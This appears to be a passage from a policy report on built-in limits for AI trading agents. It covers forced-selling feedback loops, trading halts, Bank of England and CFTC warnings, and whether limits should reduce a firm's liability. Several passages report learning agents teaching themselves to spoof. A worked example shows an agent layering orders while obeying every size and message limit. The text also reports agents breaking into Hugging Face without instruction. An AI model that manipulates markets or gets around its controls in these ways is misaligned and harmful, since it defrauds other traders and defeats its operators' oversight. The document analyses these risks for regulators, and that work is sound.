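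RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor its trading in real time. ESMA does not regard the head of the trading desk as independent, and it does not consider an IT department equipped to challenge a trader. Alerts from pre-trade controls should reach both the trader and the risk function. The firm needs written procedures for cases such as repeatedly blocked orders, with responses that range from stopping one algorithm in one instrument to cancelling orders or leaving the market entirely.

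### Proving compliance to outsiders

An examiner with access to a firm's records can rerun its decisions. The checker in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* runs an exchange's orders through a matching program with a machine-checked proof and compares the results with the actual trades, one step at a time. An examiner could similarly run a firm's proposed orders through a small, proven copy of its limits and compare the results with the firm's records. Any mismatch would reveal a fault. If there were none, the examiner would know that the limits worked on the orders in the log.

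A firm may not want to show its orders to a client, because they could reveal its strategy. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In Borjigin and He's design, the agent's actions are the secret input, and market prices and volumes are public. A program checks whether every action obeyed the volume cap, the price limit and the ban on self-trades. The firm then proves that it knows a sequence of actions that passes this check. The proof would be a few hundred bytes long, and anyone could verify it almost instantly.

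Borjigin and He checked the simulated trading logs directly and used a mock verifier instead of building the proof system. They expect a proof for one trading day to take between a few seconds and a minute, but have not measured it.

The design also doesn't ensure that the secret actions are the ones the agent took. A firm that broke its limits could invent a sequence of actions, such as a day with no trades, and prove that this sequence obeys them. To prevent this, the firm could publish a hash of each order, a short code computed from the order's data, when it sends the order. If the firm changed the order later, the hash would no longer match. Borjigin and He leave this kind of commitment to future work.

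Hashes do not show that the log is complete. If a firm logs ten orders for 400 shares and leaves out an eleventh for 5,000, it can still prove that every logged order was within a 500-share cap. An outsider would need each exchange to confirm the number and contents of the orders it received from the firm. The log would also have to cover all the firm's brokers, accounts and related instruments, or the firm could build the forbidden position through one that was left out.

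Besides the orders themselves, a log would need to record which limits were in force at each moment, who changed them and what data each check used. Proof that a volume cap held has to specify whether it uses estimated or actual volume. For a rule against spoofing, even a perfect log would not establish the trader's intent.

The software that produces the proofs can also have faults. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed an effort to verify one such system, SP1, and listed the developers' unproven assumptions, including that the system's memory is consistent and that certain lookup tables are correct.

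## What happens when many agents share the same limits

A firm can test its limits thoroughly and still help cause a crash, because other firms use similar limits. When prices become more volatile, each agent has to sell to stay within its limit, and their combined sales make prices even more volatile.

### The forced-selling loop

Suppose each firm lets its agent lose $1 million on a 1-in-100 day, a day so bad that only one in a hundred is worse. This is a value-at-risk limit. If price changes follow a normal distribution, the percentage loss on such a day is 2.33 times the daily volatility $\sigma$, so the largest position the agent can hold, in dollars, is

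$$x = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2.33\,\sigma}$$

At a volatility of 1%, each agent can hold at most about $42.9 million of the asset. If volatility doubles, an agent at that limit must sell half its position. If 50 such agents hold the same asset, they sell about $1.07 billion of it. The price falls, their estimates of volatility rise, and their limits tighten again.

Whether this continues depends on how strongly the market reacts. Let $X$ be the agents' combined position in billions of dollars and measure $\sigma$ in percent. Let $k$ be the percentage fall in price for each billion sold, and $c$ the rise in volatility, in percentage points, for each 1% fall in price. When volatility rises slightly, the agents must sell $X/\sigma$ billion for each percentage point. Those sales raise volatility by a further

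$$g = k\,c\,\frac{X}{\sigma}$$

points. If $g$ is below 1, each round of selling is smaller than the one before, and the loop dies out. If $g$ is above 1, the rounds grow.

At a volatility of 1%, the 50 agents hold $2.15 billion. Suppose $c$ is 0.2. In a deep market, where selling $1 billion lowers the price by 1%, $g$ is 0.43. In a thin market, where the same sale lowers the price by 5%, $g$ is 2.15. The table shows what happens in each market after an outside event raises volatility from 1% to 1.1%.

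| Round | Sold in the deep market, $ million | Sold in the thin market, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 195 |
| 2 | 67 | 294 |
| 3 | 22 | 306 |
| 4 | 7 | 218 |
| 5 | 2 | 117 |
| All rounds | 294 | 1,222 |
| Final volatility | 1.16% | 2.32% |

In the thin market, the selling grows until volatility reaches about 1.5%. By then the agents hold less, so each further rise in volatility forces smaller sales, and $g$ drops below 1. In total, they sell 57% of their holdings, and the price falls by 6.1%. The average agent loses about $1.9 million, almost twice what its limit allows on a 1-in-100 day, and the agents' own selling causes the whole loss.

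With one agent instead of 50, $g$ in the thin market is only 0.04. A firm that tests its agent alone in a simulator will therefore find nothing wrong with the limit.

The model leaves out buyers attracted by the lower price, who would weaken the loop, and firms that cut an agent's limit after it loses money, who would strengthen it.

### Endogenous risk and leverage limits

Danielsson and Shin (2003) use the term "endogenous risk", also their paper's title, for risk that traders create by reacting to prices and to each other. They compare it to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which brought them into step with each other and made the bridge sway more. One of the paper's market examples is the 1987 crash, in which many investors followed programs that sold as prices fell.

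In *The Impact of Risk Regulation on Price Dynamics*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004) simulated a market with and without value-at-risk limits. They found that binding limits made price falls deeper and volatility higher.

A leverage limit can force sales even if volatility stays the same. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money, borrows $400 and holds $500 of shares, the most that a leverage limit of five allows. If the price drops by 5%, the shares are worth $475 and the fund's own money falls to $75. It may now hold only 5 × $75 = $375 of shares, so it must sell $100 of shares, or 21% of its holding.

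Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2012) simulated a market of funds with leverage limits in *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility*. The funds buy an asset when it is cheap, which normally steadies the price. Price changes followed a normal distribution when the funds could not borrow. Borrowing made large falls much more common, because the funds reached their limits together and had to sell an asset they considered a bargain. The extreme moves were worse when lenders tied the limit to recent volatility, because this let the funds borrow more in calm periods and then forced them to cut back faster.

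Several episodes in 2026 followed a similar pattern. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes how hedge funds amplified moves in UK government bond yields early in the Middle East conflict by cutting debt-financed positions. The Bank's November *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes hedge funds doing the same as AI-related shares fell after the US midterm elections.

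It also cited leveraged exchange-traded funds in South Korea, a particularly clear case because their selling follows a fixed rule. A fund that promises twice the daily return of an index holds $200 of shares for every $100 its investors put in. If the index falls by 5%, the shares are worth $190 and the investors' money is worth $90. The fund now needs only $180 of shares, so it sells $10 worth, and every other fund of this type has to sell on the same day.

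The effects on other markets were limited in all these cases. None of the cases is evidence about learning agents, but a learning agent with a hard leverage limit would have to make the same sales.

### Profiting from other traders' forced sales

A trader who knows that another trader must sell can sell first and buy back afterward. In the model in *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005), other large traders sell alongside the distressed trader, so the price falls too far before it recovers, and the distressed trader receives less. The model also shows that a trader can profit by pushing the price down far enough to cause another trader's crisis, which can then spread to other traders and markets.

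For example, suppose an agent has to sell 200,000 shares priced at $100, and every 100,000 shares sold lowers the price by $1. If it sells alone, it receives an average of $99. If a predator first sells 100,000 borrowed shares at an average of $99.50, the agent receives an average of $98. The predator then buys its shares back at an average of $97.50 and makes $200,000, the same amount the agent loses compared with selling alone.

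Shared limits make forced sales easier to predict. A trader that learns one agent's threshold, perhaps from a regulator's template or a popular software product, may then know the threshold of 50 agents. A learning agent might discover how to profit from the forced sales without being told the threshold. The trade is a round trip, in which the trader sells before the forced sales and buys back afterwards, and agents have already learned profitable round trips in simulation.

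### What each kind of limit does in a falling market

Loss, volatility and leverage limits can all turn a holder into a seller. An inventory limit set as a fixed number of shares does not tighten when the price falls, but it can stop a market maker from buying more. Suppose 20 market makers each have room for another $10 million of shares. Together they can buy $200 million, and the first round of selling in the table would use up almost all of it. After that, each sale would move the price further, and a deep market could become thin. If risk managers then cut the inventory limits, the market makers would have to sell as well.

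The 2010 US flash crash suggests how quickly this capacity can run out. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the CFTC and SEC describe 14 seconds in which high-frequency traders mostly passed contracts back and forth, trading over 27,000 stock-index futures contracts but buying only about 200 more than they sold.

Price collars and order size caps slow forced selling without reducing the amount the agents must sell. With a cap of $100,000 per order, the 50 agents would need about 10,700 orders to sell $1.07 billion. A collar can also block a sale that an agent's loss limit requires, although an adaptive collar would widen as volatility rose. Both limits also apply to buyers, so a size cap makes each bid smaller, and a collar whose reference price has fallen too far can block higher bids.

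A limit based on trading volume can speed up selling. On the day of the flash crash, an investor used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders raised the volume by trading with each other, so the algorithm sold faster and finished in about 20 minutes.

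Message caps cause trouble when many market makers reach them at once, which is most likely when prices are moving quickly. Selling is easy at first because the market makers cannot cancel their existing bids, but once those bids fill, the market makers cannot replace them.

### Are prices drawn toward trading halts?

A trading halt could interrupt the loop, but traders may rush to sell before the halt begins. Researchers call this the magnet effect. In Subrahmanyam's model in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), traders who fear being locked in trade earlier, which can make the halt more likely. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues found a similar result in their model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), where the halt rule also lowered the share price and raised volatility.

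The evidence from real markets is mixed:

- Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied five-minute returns in Taiwan, where exchange rules limited how far a share could move in a day. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, they found that prices accelerated toward the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak.
- Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*. A Spanish stock that hit its limit went into a short auction, so traders could still expect to trade within minutes.
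- Hautsch and Horvath (2019) studied trading pauses on Nasdaq in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* The pauses helped the market find a new price, but volatility and spreads were higher afterward.

The best-known warning comes from China in January 2016, when a new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. The market hit both thresholds on two of the rule's first four days, and on the second of those days it was open for less than half an hour. The regulator then suspended the rule. The thresholds were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly, before the second.

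The flash crash suggests that a trading pause can also calm a market. The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed, the price stabilized and began to recover. Traders had little reason to rush to sell ahead of such a short pause.

A learning agent could pick up the magnet effect from experience. If its simulator includes halts and the price tends to be lower after them, selling before a halt is profitable. The agent may also learn to act ahead of its own limits, selling when it observes volatility approaching the level at which it will have to sell. If other agents do the same, the selling still happens, but earlier.

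### The Bank of England's warnings in 2026

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system, asked in March 2026 for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, described some of that work in a letter to Parliament on April 1, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She wrote that the Bank was developing simulations with foreign counterparts to find out when AI agents might herd and amplify a crisis.

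She went further at a European Central Bank conference in Sintra on June 30. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, warned that agents that respond to the same triggers in similar ways could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift. She named three things for the simulations to explore:

- whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough
- whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals
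- whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

Policy goals in an agent's objective would work like a penalty, while a market-wide halt would be a hard limit.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, returned to the subject on November 11 in a speech called "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, *Speeches*). He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (reported in Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In 2024 he had argued that every trading algorithm needs internal stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch (reported in Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). Both positions are reasonable, but agents with stop limits at similar levels could themselves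 amplify volatility.

According to the Bank of England's record of the FPC's November 19 meeting, recent incidents had shown a growing risk that agents, alone or in groups, would act against their developers' intentions. The committee called for strong access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing. These measures would help with a misaligned agent, but the forced-selling loop can occur without misalignment. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee recognized that harm could occur even if each system did what its designers intended.

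The same article reports that the FPC considers use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited so far. In an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of full-survey respondents used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial firms in general. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

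### Evidence on learning agents

*Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a simulated market in which large language models act as portfolio managers. Researchers will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules to learn how the models respond to constraints over time and what makes their decisions more or less alike. BIS started the project in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank and lists it as ongoing.

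Existing experiments suggest that group behavior depends on the type of agent. Simulated investors that used Q-learning coordinated well, but too many of them withdrew their money when there was a risk of default. Language models in classic herding experiments relied mainly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people do. However, they did herd when researchers told them to maximize profit, which is a trading agent's usual goal, and herding was the profitable choice.

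None of these experiments gave a group of learning agents the same hard limits and then raised volatility. A fairly simple test would be to train 50 agents in one simulated market, give them all the same value-at-risk limit, raise volatility, and compare the price path with one from a run where their limits differ. The agents should train together, because an agent trained alone would never have experienced the other 49 selling.

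Even without such an experiment, it is clear that once an agent is over a limit that requires it to sell, what it has learned hardly matters. Learning still affects how large a position it holds beforehand, how early it starts to sell, and whether other agents buy.

### Would losses be larger without limits?

One argument for keeping the limits is that removing them would be worse. Suppose the fund from the earlier example, with $100 of its own money and $400 of debt, had no leverage limit and never sold. A 20% fall in the price would wipe out its own money, and the lender would then have to sell all $400 of shares at once, probably in the middle of a crisis. The limit replaces this one large sale with several smaller ones and protects the lender. Limits also stop faulty agents, which can do enormous damage in a calm market.

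Thurner and colleagues' model is a strong argument for limits, but a weaker one for limits that tighten as volatility rises. The market in the model was calmest under the strictest limit, a ban on borrowing by the funds, which helped because it was in place before the crisis. The best protection is therefore a limit that keeps positions moderate in calm periods and needs little change afterward.

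### Varying and slowing the limits

One remedy is for firms to use different thresholds. Suppose 50 agents each sell $20 million when the price has fallen by a certain percentage, and each sale lowers the price by another 0.1%. The table compares agents that all sell after a 5% fall with agents whose thresholds are spread evenly from 2% to 12%.

| Fall caused by outside events | Total fall, same threshold | Total fall, spread thresholds |
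|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 4% |
| 5% | 10% | 8% |
| 6% | 11% | 10% |
| 8% | 13% | 13% |

Spreading the thresholds removes the sudden jump at 5%, but it makes small falls somewhat worse and does not help with very large ones. The thresholds must also be far enough apart that one sale does not trigger the next. Here they are 0.2 percentage points apart, and each sale lowers the price by 0.1 points.

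ESMA lets each firm choose its own method, which should produce some variety. That variety would disappear if firms bought the same risk software and kept its default settings.

Gradual tightening gives an agent several days to get back within its limit. This helps if buyers arrive or volatility falls in the meantime. Otherwise the agents sell the same total amount, only more slowly. The firm also carries extra risk while it waits. An agent that keeps its $42.9 million position after volatility doubles would lose $2 million on a 1-in-100 day instead of $1 million.

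### Buffers and market-wide halts

A firm can avoid much of the forced selling by setting its limit as if volatility were always at least 2%. The agent can then hold only $21.5 million in a calm market, half of what it could otherwise hold, but it does not have to sell when volatility rises from 1% to 2%. Few firms are likely to do this voluntarily, because the firm alone gives up the larger position while every holder of the asset benefits from the steadier price.

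Bank regulation shows that a buffer also has to be usable. The Bank of England requires banks to hold a buffer of extra capital, which it can release in a crisis, as it did after the Brexit referendum and at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. But banks keep more capital than the rules require, partly because obstacles such as automatic restrictions on dividends discourage them from using their buffers. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee wants a single buffer without those automatic restrictions.

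A trading firm could make the same mistake by requiring its agent to sell as soon as it enters the buffer. The firm should instead use two thresholds, a lower one at which the mask stops the agent from buying more and a higher one at which the agent must sell.

A market-wide halt is the only one of these remedies that stops every agent at once. US exchanges stop all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, and again at 13%, unless it is late in the day. At 20% they close for the day. These thresholds are much further apart than China's were. But the agents will still be over their limits when trading resumes, and will start selling again unless something has changed. Firms should decide in advance who may relax which limits during a halt, and for how long. That person needs to check first that the agent is not causing the fall.

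## Whether built-in limits should reduce a firm's liability

A trading firm can build in every limit that the law requires, test them thoroughly and still discover that its agent has manipulated a market. Regulators and courts must then decide whether the limits count in the firm's favor. A rule that promises a firm better treatment if it meets set conditions is called a safe harbor, and it could take one of four forms:

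- Full immunity: a firm with the limits is not liable.
- A rebuttable presumption: the court assumes that the firm complied unless the regulator proves otherwise.
- An affirmative defense: the firm escapes liability if it proves that it met the conditions.
- A lower penalty: the firm is liable but pays less.

The presumption and the affirmative defense differ in who has to supply the evidence. If nobody can reconstruct what the agent did on a certain day, the firm wins under a presumption but loses under an affirmative defense.

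### What the law says now

EU, UK and US law already require many of these limits, and having them is not a general defense to a manipulation charge. How much a firm's state of mind matters depends on the charge.

| | Civil manipulation case | Criminal manipulation case | Inadequate controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A misleading effect is enough | Intent | No intent needed |
| UK | A misleading effect is enough | Intent | No intent needed |
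| US | Intent for spoofing, recklessness for some other charges | Intent | No intent needed |

Cornerstone Research's *Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations* (2024) explains that the UK and the EU have no specific spoofing offense. They treat spoofing as market manipulation under Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, because it is likely to give a false impression of supply, demand or price. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex (2024) defines a "person" as a natural or legal person, so if a learning agent layers orders, the manipulator is the firm, not the software. Even if the firm bought the agent from another company, ESMA considers the firm fully and solely responsible for complying with the EU's algorithmic trading rules when it uses the agent.

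The EU has one narrow defense to manipulation. A firm can show that it had legitimate reasons for its orders and followed an accepted market practice, which is one approved by a national regulator. These practices mostly concern contracts under which a company pays a broker to keep its shares easy to trade, and they do not cover order limits.

The UK used to have something closer to a safe harbor. Until 2016, its regulator could not fine a person for market abuse if there were reasonable grounds to believe the person had taken all reasonable precautions to avoid it. The UK dropped this protection when the Market Abuse Regulation took effect.

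In the US, a firm that accidentally trained an agent to spoof, as Byrd's profit-seeking trader learned to do, might escape a spoofing charge even without a safe harbor, because the firm would not have intended to cancel any orders. Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, asks whether anything can substitute for scienter, or a guilty state of mind, when no person is behind a financial crime. He wrote after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 without a human telling them to. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, finds a similar split in other areas of US law, where companies are liable for what their autonomous agents do under consumer protection law but may not be under criminal hacking laws.

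The market access rule applies regardless of intent, so the SEC did not have to prove that Knight meant to break it. US securities law does not treat a broker as having failed to supervise someone if the broker had procedures that it could reasonably expect to prevent and detect the violation, and followed them without reason to think they were failing. But this protection is for supervising another person, so it is unclear whether it would cover an agent that is only software.

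A safe harbor from manipulation charges would therefore have more effect in the EU and the UK, where a firm can commit manipulation without intending to, than in the US.

### The CFTC's forum on trading agents

The CFTC held a public forum on AI in derivatives markets on October 28, 2026. One of its two sessions covered agents that trade for market participants and the CFTC requirements that might apply to them. The agenda did not announce any regulatory decision, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026).

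CFTC chair Michael Selig gave the example of a refrigerator that stakes Ether (locks up the cryptocurrency to earn rewards) and spends the rewards on groceries. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026), he used it to ask whether the developer would have to register, who is responsible for what an agent does, and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. Current rules assume that regulators can identify each participant and its role. Selig also warned that agents built on similar models might make correlated trades.

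CFTC Chair Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for feedback, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. He also indicated that the agency may write new rules for AI and that trading algorithms will need guardrails, according to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*.

No one, including the CFTC, appears to have published a proposal to reduce a firm's liability because it built hard limits into a learning agent, which would be different from requiring those limits. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee questioned the SEC about agentic trading on retail brokerage platforms, including the accountability of AI developers (Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*).

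### Testing the case for a safe harbor

The case for a safe harbor has four premises: limits reduce harm, firms underinvest in them without a reward, outsiders can verify compliance, and legal certainty lowers the cost of lawful market making.

The first premise is true of mistakes such as Citigroup's, which a hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped. It is much weaker for manipulation, because a spoofer can stay within its size limits and message caps.

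*Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets*, a 2020 Oxford thesis, further weakens the premise by arguing that the EU's rules wrongly assume that algorithmic trading has meaningfully added to the risk of manipulation. If so, limits on algorithms have less manipulation to prevent, although the thesis predates the experiments in which learning agents taught themselves to spoof. The thesis also disputes the assumption that simple execution algorithms are less risky than others. Knight's router supports this point, so a safe harbor should not have easier conditions for simple programs.

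The second premise depends on who bears the losses. Suppose better limits cost a firm $1 million a year and lower the annual chance of a harmful episode from 5% to 2%. Each episode costs other traders $60 million, and the firm expects to pay $30 million per episode after allowing for the chance that nobody detects it. The limits save other traders an average of 0.03 × 60 = $1.8 million a year, but they save the firm only 0.03 × 30 = $0.9 million. That is less than the limits cost, so the firm does not buy them.

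A safe harbor can change that decision. The middle columns of this table show the firm's expected yearly cost in millions of dollars, including the cost of the limits. The last column shows how much a firm that already has the limits would save by adding a check that lowers the chance of an episode from 2% to 1%.

| Treatment of firms with the limits | Cost without limits | Cost with limits | Saving from an extra check |
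|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.30 |
| Half the penalty | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| Immunity | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

Any discount above one-sixth would persuade this firm to buy the limits, so immunity is far more than it needs. Immunity also removes the firm's reason to take further precautions. A firm that pays half the penalty would still add the extra check if it cost $0.1 million.

Regulators could also persuade the firm to adopt the limits without offering a discount. If larger fines or better detection raised the firm's expected payment per episode from $30 million to more than $33.3 million, the limits would save the firm more than they cost.

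The first two premises are rarely both strong in the same case. Limits work best against mistakes, but a firm already has good reason to prevent those because they lose it money. Knight's trading loss, for example, was far larger than its penalty. A firm has less incentive to prevent manipulation because it earns the firm money, but limits are also least effective against manipulation.

The third premise is reasonable for limits on size, price and position, which an examiner can check against a complete log, but even a complete log isn't enough to verify that a quote was genuine.

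The fourth premise is plausible, because a market maker's cancelled quotes can match the pattern of layering. But the saving may be small. If a market maker has a 1% chance each year of a mistaken investigation that costs $5 million, its expected cost is $50,000 a year. Spread over 200 million shares, that is 0.025 cents a share. A firm that fears losing its license might value certainty at more than this. But if the rules were precise enough to reassure that firm, a manipulator would also learn from them what it can get away with.

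### What existing safe harbors suggest

SEC Rule 10b5-1 gives insiders, such as executives who sell their own company's shares, an affirmative defense if they set up a trading plan in good faith before learning any inside information. The plan can specify the amounts, prices and dates or leave them to a written formula, algorithm or computer program.

Insiders appear to have exploited the original version of the rule, which took effect in 2000. In *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009), Jagolinzer found that sales under these plans tended to precede poor company performance and earned higher abnormal returns than sales by colleagues without plans. Insiders also tended to end their sales plans early when good performance was coming. Choosing when to start and stop a plan gave them an advantage even if they never changed a trade inside it.

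The SEC tightened the rule in December 2022. Directors and officers must now wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before making the first trade, and most other people must wait 30. The SEC also restricted overlapping plans and plans for a single trade, and required insiders to act in good faith for as long as the plan lasts. More is known about how people exploited the original rule than about how well the changes work.

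Better Regulation's *Article 9 Legitimate behaviour* reproduces the EU's version for firms. When one department of a bank has inside information and another trades, the regulator cannot infer insider dealing merely because the bank possessed the information. This protection applies only if the bank had effective internal arrangements to ensure that nobody who made or influenced the decision had the information, and if it did not encourage the trade. The protection fails if the regulator establishes an illegitimate reason for the trade. Article 9 covers only insider dealing, so it does not protect a firm accused of manipulation.

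Rule 10b5-1 and Article 9 make sense because a person who meets their conditions probably did not commit the offense. Someone who fixed a trade before learning a secret did not use the secret to decide on it. A cap of 500 shares is different, because an agent can obey it and still be layering. An agent that cannot cancel or change its orders is a better comparison, because spoofing involves placing an order and then withdrawing it. A presumption that such an agent did not spoof would be reasonable, though few market makers could use it.

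The UK's offense of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 1, 2025, applies to large organizations whose employees or other associates commit fraud to benefit them. An organization has a defense if it can prove it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The defense encourages broad precautions but offers little certainty, because a court decides what was reasonable after the fraud. The offense is too recent to judge by its results. The UK's older offense of failing to prevent bribery has a similar defense, which a jury rejected in 2018 when Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, tried to use it.

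The fraud offense would be hard to apply to a learning agent because it requires a person to have committed one of a list of crimes. The list also does not include market manipulation, although some manipulation may also be fraud.

Several US states protect companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity standard and still suffer a data breach. Their laws use different options:

- Ohio gives these companies an affirmative defense to certain lawsuits. When the standard changes, they have one year to catch up.
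- Utah also has an affirmative defense, but a company loses it if it knew of a threat, failed to act within a reasonable time, and the threat led to the breach.
- Connecticut only protects companies from punitive damages, which courts add as a punishment, so victims can still recover their losses.

There is little evidence on whether these laws have reduced breaches. A hacked company is usually a victim of the crime, whereas a firm whose agent manipulates a market profits from the manipulation. This is a reason to give trading firms less protection than Ohio gives hacked companies.

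### Conditions that answer the objections

The main objection to the safe harbor is that an agent can manipulate the market without breaching any limit. The simplest answer is for the safe harbor to cover mistaken orders and inadequate controls but not manipulation, unless the agent's design makes the alleged manipulation impossible. The firm should also lose its protection if it knew about a problem and let the agent continue, as in Utah. Otherwise it could look for an agent that earns money by layering and rely on its limits to avoid prosecution.

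Firms would also have a reason to choose loose thresholds. Citigroup had a hard block on orders in a single stock, but the limit was far larger than the whole basket the trader meant to sell. A firm should therefore have to justify each limit with its own trading data and the largest loss it is willing to accept. The limits must also apply to combined orders across accounts, venues and related instruments, or the agent could exceed them by splitting its orders.

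The conditions for reduced liability should specify how to calculate a limit and let each firm work out its own value. Publishing one set of thresholds would be simpler for the regulator, but it would give every firm a reason to adopt the same values, which raises the risk that firms will be forced to sell at the same time.

Experience with Rule 10b5-1 suggests another condition, that a loosened limit should give no protection for its first 30 days. Otherwise, a firm could loosen a limit just before a profitable trade and tighten it afterward. The firm could still loosen its limits in an emergency, but at its own risk.

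Fixed standards become outdated, particularly when the agent keeps learning. The protection could expire after a year, or sooner if retraining changes the agent's behavior by more than a set amount. EU firms already have to assess their algorithmic trading every year. ESMA expects this assessment to cover the rules article by article and to state whether the firm considers itself compliant with each. The risk management function prepares it and senior management approves it. A firm could use this assessment and complete logs to claim the protection, and could lose the protection if the assessment was false.

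The last objection is that a safe harbor leaves victims to bear any harm the limits fail to prevent. A lower penalty avoids much of this problem if it reduces only the fine, and the firm still has to give up its profits and compensate the people it harmed.

### One firm under the four options

Suppose a market-making firm limits its agent to 500 shares per order and a worst-case position of 5,000 shares, and also sets a price collar and a message cap. The agent learns to bid for 100 shares and then offer 400 at each of three higher prices. When somebody sells to its bid, the agent cancels the offers. Every order is within the limits.

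The agent does this for 12 weeks and earns $2 million at a steady rate. After six weeks, the firm's surveillance system flags the pattern, but nobody acts. The usual penalty is a $10 million fine, half of it for each six-week period, and the firm must also give up the profit. The last column of the table shows the chance of detection above which layering loses the firm money on average.

| Rule | Result | Firm pays | Break-even chance of detection |
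|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | Liable for all 12 weeks | $12 million | 17% |
| Full immunity | Not liable | Nothing | None |
| Rebuttable presumption | The order records rebut it | $12 million | 17% |
| Affirmative defense | Succeeds only for the first six weeks | $6 million | 33% |
| Lower penalty | Liable, with half the fine | $7 million | 29% |

The presumption does not change the outcome here because the orders form a clear pattern. If the orders were fewer or less clear, the regulator might fail to rebut the presumption, and the firm would pay nothing. The affirmative defense fails after week six because the firm ignored its own alert.

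The table assumes that the regulator could prove manipulation if there were no safe harbor. That would be easiest under EU or UK civil law, where the misleading effect of the offers is enough. In the US, the first six weeks might not count as spoofing. The firm's failure to act on the alert would be evidence about its state of mind from then on, but would not prove that it intended the cancellations.

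Under the conditions proposed above, the firm would get no reduction for the layering, because its limits do not show that the offers were genuine. If the regulator also charged the firm with inadequate controls, the firm could ask for a lower fine, but only for the first six weeks.

Even a full penalty deters a firm only if the firm expects to still exist when the penalty is due. *Europe's Watchdogs Urged to Curb More Aggressive HFT Practices* (Flanagan, 2013) reports that UK regulators fined the Canadian firm Swift Trade £8 million for layering orders on the London Stock Exchange in 2008. The fine survived a legal challenge, but by then Swift Trade was defunct. A regulator could require firms with learning agents to hold enough capital or insurance to cover a large penalty, which would protect victims whether or not there is a safe harbor.
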